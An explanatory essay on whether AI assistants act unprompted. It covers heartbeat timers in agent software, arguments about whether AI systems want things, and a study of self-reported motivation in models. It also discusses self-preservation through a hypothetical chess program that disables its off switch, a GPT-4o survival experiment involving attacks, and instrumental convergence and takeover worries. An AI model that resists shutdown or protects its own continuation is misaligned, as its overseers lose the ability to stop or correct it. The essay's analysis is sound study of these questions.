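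### Between one request and the next

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights, and the file does nothing until a program uses it. When a user sends a message, the program adds it to the earlier conversation and breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The program stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

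Nothing about the conversation changes while the assistant waits. If the user types "thanks" after eight hours, the probabilities for the next reply are the same as they would have been after eight seconds, unless the program adds the time to the text. A rat left alone for eight hours gets hungrier, so it has a new reason to act even if its cage hasn't changed. The assistant has no variable like hunger that changes as it waits, so it can't become bored or impatient, even though it can write well about boredom.

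Something outside the model has to start a reply. After that, each token leads to the next, and the model continues by default until it produces the end marker. The weights and the text determine how long this takes. Some of the dispute about what AI wants comes from treating starting and continuing as one ability.

### Making an assistant start by itself

The simplest way to make an assistant start working is to send it requests on a timer. OpenClaw is a program that lets people run their own assistant and talk to it through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Its *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (January 2026) describes a "heartbeat" that sent the model a stored message every 30 minutes. The message was a prompt to read a file of instructions if there was one, consider outstanding tasks, and sometimes check on the user during the day. The program sent it as a user message, so the model processed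 it much like any other request.

By October the default message was much narrower. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, it told the model to follow a checklist if the owner had provided one, and not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model was to answer with a code that the program hides from the owner. An assistant with nothing to report could run 48 times a day without its owner seeing a message. Owners who wanted the assistant to act more on its own initiative had to set that up themselves, for example by scheduling regular inbox checks.

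Events can also wake the assistant. When a long-running command finishes, the program can run the model again to deal with the result, even if the owner has switched off the heartbeat. For some of these events, the program leaves at least 30 seconds between turns and pauses after five starts within a minute, so that a burst of events doesn't keep the model running constantly.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* (November 2026) replaces the separate heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. Setting up the program creates one job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes and waits until the assistant is idle. If the owner leaves its checklist empty, the program skips the check. If the owner deletes the job, it stays deleted.

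Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another agent, Hermes. The user gives Hermes a recurring instruction, such as to check every ten minutes on software they have just released. The program sends the instruction only when the interval has passed and the conversation is idle.

Some agents also start work when their user is away. A script periodically checks whether the user is still there and, after half an hour of absence, sends a stored message that prompts the agent to begin. The agent may then spend the night checking the computer's security or writing small tools, within limits the user set beforehand.

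### An occasion or a motive?

A timer almost meets the definition of motivation. The assistant does nothing for 30 minutes and then runs, although nothing around it has changed. The timer is outside the model but part of the assistant the owner installed, just as the timer in Brooks's wandering robot was part of the robot. If the whole installation counts as the agent, the activity its timer starts is spontaneous.

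However, a timer does not adjust to the assistant's circumstances. A meal makes *Hydra* jump less often, but a 30-minute timer restarts whether the assistant has just prevented a disaster or found nothing to do.

The timer also doesn't determine what the assistant does when it wakes. OpenClaw's interval was 30 minutes in both January and October, but the January message prompted the model to look for unfinished business, while the October message kept a new installation quiet unless something needed attention. The message and the model's response to it determined whether a wake-up led to any work.

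So a timer supplies an occasion to act, and any motive has to come from something else. It could be something quite simple. Suppose an agent keeps a list of its skills, sorted into categories, and at each wake-up it gives every category a score:

B = 10 × (1 − n/(m + 1))

n is the number of skills in the category, and m is the average number across all categories. Negative scores count as zero. If the average is 4, a category with one skill scores 8 and a category with four scores 2. The same wake-up message then leads the agent to practise whatever it has neglected, and the score falls as the agent learns. The score is a motive in the intermediate sense, and it resembles a need because acting on it reduces it.

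The score still affects only what the agent does once the timer wakes it. If every category had four skills, each would score 2, and the timer would wake the agent as often as before. A designer could change this by letting a high score shorten the interval, so that the agent would start more often when it had more to learn.

An agent in OpenClaw has some control over when it starts, because it has a tool for creating and rescheduling jobs. If its owner asks it at noon to watch for a delivery, it can decide to check at six o'clock and schedule a job for then. The owner's request still led to the later start, but so did the agent's own decision about when to check.

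### Is waiting only a design choice?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that language models wait to be asked because companies build them as passive systems that answer requests, and that nothing prevents a machine from starting its own actions. On this view, connecting a model to a program that runs continuously and monitors its surroundings begins to remove the limitation.

Sekatskaya also explains why this seems strange. Every animal that can plan can also start acting, because animals had to search for food and avoid predators before they evolved more complex thought. Language models learned to reason from human writing and never had to start acting. Sekatskaya concludes that reasoning does not require the ability to start acting, and that the link between the two is an accident of evolution.

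Adding a heartbeat requires no change to the model's weights, which supports the point about engineering. The point about animals needs a qualification, because patients with auto-activation deficit can reason well when prompted but start very little themselves. However, these patients have brain injuries, and an animal like this would probably not live long, which fits the evolutionary explanation.

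Sekatskaya's standard for autonomous action requires a system to persist over time and start its own sequences of operations to achieve long-term objectives. It is harder to say whether an assistant with a heartbeat meets this standard. The program keeps the assistant running and starts it regularly, but the assistant's objectives may come entirely from a checklist its owner wrote. If that were enough, a program that backs up a computer every night would nearly qualify. Engineering probably explains why assistants wait, but adding a timer does not give an assistant an objective of its own.

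### Why would an AI do anything unasked?

The dispute over whether AI wants anything is mostly about future systems that might harm people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one can treat an advanced AI as though it had desires, and that its needs will be incompatible with humanity's. The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions the premise that people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

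The sceptic can ask the question without mentioning desires. Even if an AI can work out the best way to reach any outcome, what would make it carry out the plan if nobody had told it to?

A common answer is that training a model on results gives it wants. After a model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further on human feedback. People compare replies, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The model's choice of words then depends partly on how those words tend to affect a reader, which is at least a step towards acting for the sake of an outcome.

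Another answer is that a model may pick up goals through imitation. Much of the training text comes from people who were trying to persuade, sell or win. A model can predict what such a person will write next more accurately if it represents the person's goal, and a suitable prompt may then lead it to pursue the same goal.

Both answers are plausible, but neither explains how a model could start acting without being asked, because in both cases a message comes first. Many people who give these answers would accept this. They worry that a model will do something other than its job once somebody has switched it on, not that it will start running by itself while stored on a disk. For example, a robot that has learned to imitate good runs through an obstacle course might, once switched on in a building where it is strong enough to break through the walls, do so because of an aim it picked up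 in training.

A system could resist being stopped without ever starting anything. Ordinary chess programs do nothing to avoid being switched off, because they consider only moves on the board. Suppose a program wins 80% of the games it finishes and counts unfinished games as losses, and its owner switches it off during half of its games. Its chance of winning is then 40%. If a designer added the off switch to the program's model of the game, along with a move that disables the switch, that move would raise the chance to 80%, and an ordinary search for the best move would choose it. The program would still wait for someone to begin each game.

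### What success at long tasks requires

The best-known argument that capable AI will want things rests on a behavioural definition, under which a system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards it whatever gets in its way. On this argument, long tasks require such persistence. A biologist cannot plan in advance for every possible result of every experiment. If a project had 20 experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan would have about 3.5 billion branches. The practical alternative is to look at each result and work out the next step towards the target. So an AI that succeeds at long tasks in a surprising world must be good at getting back on course, and by this definition it wants something.

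This definition is broad enough that McFarland's marble would want, a little, to be at the bottom of its bowl, since it also returns there when someone pushes it aside. Defenders of the argument can accept this because they treat wanting as a matter of degree, and a marble can overcome very few obstacles.

A more serious objection is that this kind of wanting may not be the dangerous kind. After each result, a program can prompt a model for the next step towards X and then carry it out. Together they keep correcting course towards X, but if someone replaces X with Y in the prompt, the same model helps to achieve Y just as readily. The usual worries about AI depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants, and here they can change the goal by editing a line of text. The chess program is another example, because it recovers well from bad positions but does nothing if its opponent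 tips over the board.

Defenders reply that the argument is only that the AI would want something, not that it would want to do the task it was given. A person who answers a question usually has some further reason, such as being paid, and an AI good enough at answering hard questions might also have aims that its answers served. This is possible, but success at the task is weak evidence for it. An aim that stayed the same when the prompt changed would be better evidence.

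They can also reply that the combined system might do harm even if the model inside it wants nothing. This seems right, and developers have a reason to build such systems, because having a person approve every step slows the work down.

The agents on the simulated island show that an agent can persist at an activity without being able to start one on its own initiative reliably. Agent 1 kept returning to the Spire, yet agents like it often did not act again until they received another message. If long tasks require wanting, they require the kind that keeps an activity going, and an agent can have plenty of that and still wait for someone else to prompt it.

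### Selected to be useful

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) compares training with evolution in reply to the idea that intelligence brings wants with it. Drexler describes current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. They can represent goals and reason about them without having goals they pursue unprompted.

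Natural selection works on whole organisms. An organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation came before every other ability that animals evolved. In training, developers change weights, designs and data and keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, which do not include the system's own survival. A useless intermediate version of a model still helps determine how to adjust the weights, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to later animals.

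Drexler compares AI systems with domestic animals, which people bred for work, docility or milk, leaving them somewhat less able to live in the wild. The comparison is imperfect because breeding changed the drives of the animals' wild ancestors without removing them. A sheepdog still gets hungry and looks for food. Language models had no wild ancestors, so they could not inherit such drives directly.

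AI systems may inherit something indirectly, though, by imitating the pursuit of survival and power in human writing, which Drexler calls the mimicry channel. Drexler sees this as a pattern that certain contexts bring out, so he considers it easier to change than a drive around which evolution has organised a whole animal. The survival experiment by Masumori and Ikegami gives this some support, because a sentence telling GPT-4o it was in a game greatly reduced its attacks.

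The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives a system a reason to keep running and gather resources, an idea often called instrumental convergence. Drexler points out that this holds only for systems that act on final goals, and that being intelligent is not enough. The modified chess program acts on a final goal during a game, which is why it disables the switch, but it has no goal to protect between games.

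In a footnote, Drexler adds that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because training rewards a model for what it does after a task begins and usually not for starting one.

The argument is less persuasive about persistence. An assistant that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful, so selection for usefulness should favour systems that keep going. Drexler partly allows for this by accepting that goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour can come from reinforcement learning, imitation, designs that maintain goals, or commercial pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. One expects systems that do long tasks to want things, while the other expects this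 only under certain conditions, but demand for long tasks may well create those conditions.

Drexler's alternative is to divide large projects as organisations do. Some models would propose plans, people would choose among the plans, other models would carry out limited tasks, and others would check the results. No single system would have to pursue the whole project. This seems workable, but it depends on people continuing to choose even when letting the models decide would be quicker.

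Selecting assistants for usefulness can also favour those that act without being asked. OpenClaw has heartbeats so that the model can bring things to its owner's attention, and its default message was narrowed to stop the model from repeatedly going over old conversations. An assistant bred for usefulness, as Drexler would put it, might end up with about as much initiative as its owner will tolerate.

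### Does reported motivation track effort?

Arguments about selection can't show whether a given model has anything like motivation once someone has asked it to work. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting methods that psychologists use with people. The researchers wrote 1,305 small tasks, including programming, creative writing, tedious counting and things a language model cannot do or should refuse to do. Five models rated, on a scale up to 100, how motivated they were to do each task. They did the task in a separate session, and another language model judged the answer on seven qualities, including effort. The models also rated their motivation afterwards, with their answer in view.

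When a model rated the same task twice, its two ratings usually agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. Coding tasks tended to score high, and counting from one to a billion scored low. The next table gives the average correlations between a model's ratings and its work, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure of the work | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
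|---|---|---|
| Judged effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Judged completion | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Reported motivation tracks effort, but loosely. The rating given before the task shares about 10% of its variation with effort and only 3% with the length of the answer, as measured by the squared correlation. The ratings given afterwards match better, but by then the model's input included its answer, and the ratings may have been based on that.

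Even the ratings given beforehand may reflect the task more than any state of the model. If a task is impossible or illegal, a model may both report low motivation and give a short refusal. Nahum and colleagues also had the models rate separate aspects of their motivation, which grouped into a "want" factor (interest, challenge and value) and an "able" factor (mastery and fear). The overall rating rose with both factors, so a low rating could mean that the model predicted it would fail.

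Nahum and colleagues added a sentence before a task without changing the task itself, which is closer to comparing a hungry rat with a full one. Some sentences promised $1,000, threatened punishment or appealed to a purpose. Others called the task meaningless or said that effort would make no difference.

The discouraging sentences lowered reported motivation, judged effort, performance and answer length. The encouraging ones reliably raised reported motivation, but their effects on effort and performance varied by model. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of earning it in every model except Llama 3. If the reports measured a single state that drove effort, the encouraging sentences should have raised effort more consistently.

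The discouraging sentences are also hard to distinguish from instructions. One told the model that there was "no point in trying hard". A model that then tries less hard may have lost motivation, or it may have taken the sentence as a request for less work. Nahum and colleagues avoid this question by studying only behaviour, and they do not claim that motivation exists as an internal state. All the models they tested were over a year old when the study appeared.

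The evidence from choices is somewhat better. Researchers showed the models pairs of tasks and had them pick one to carry out, but stopped them before they began. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average in a separate session. When it picked a different task the second time, its ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The ratings therefore predict something about a model's behaviour in a conversation where it has not seen them.

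None of this tests whether a model would start acting without being asked, because every task began with a prompt and the models could not decline both tasks in a pair. In the terms used for the other cases, the study is about what steers a model and how much it does once someone has asked.

To find out where the ratings might come from, Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated with people's expectations of both humans (0.47) and AI (0.39), although the two sets of expectations were unrelated to each other. People expected humans, but not AI, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models' ratings of their own motivation to do this were high, which is easier to explain by imitation of human writing than by any benefit a language model could get from volunteering.
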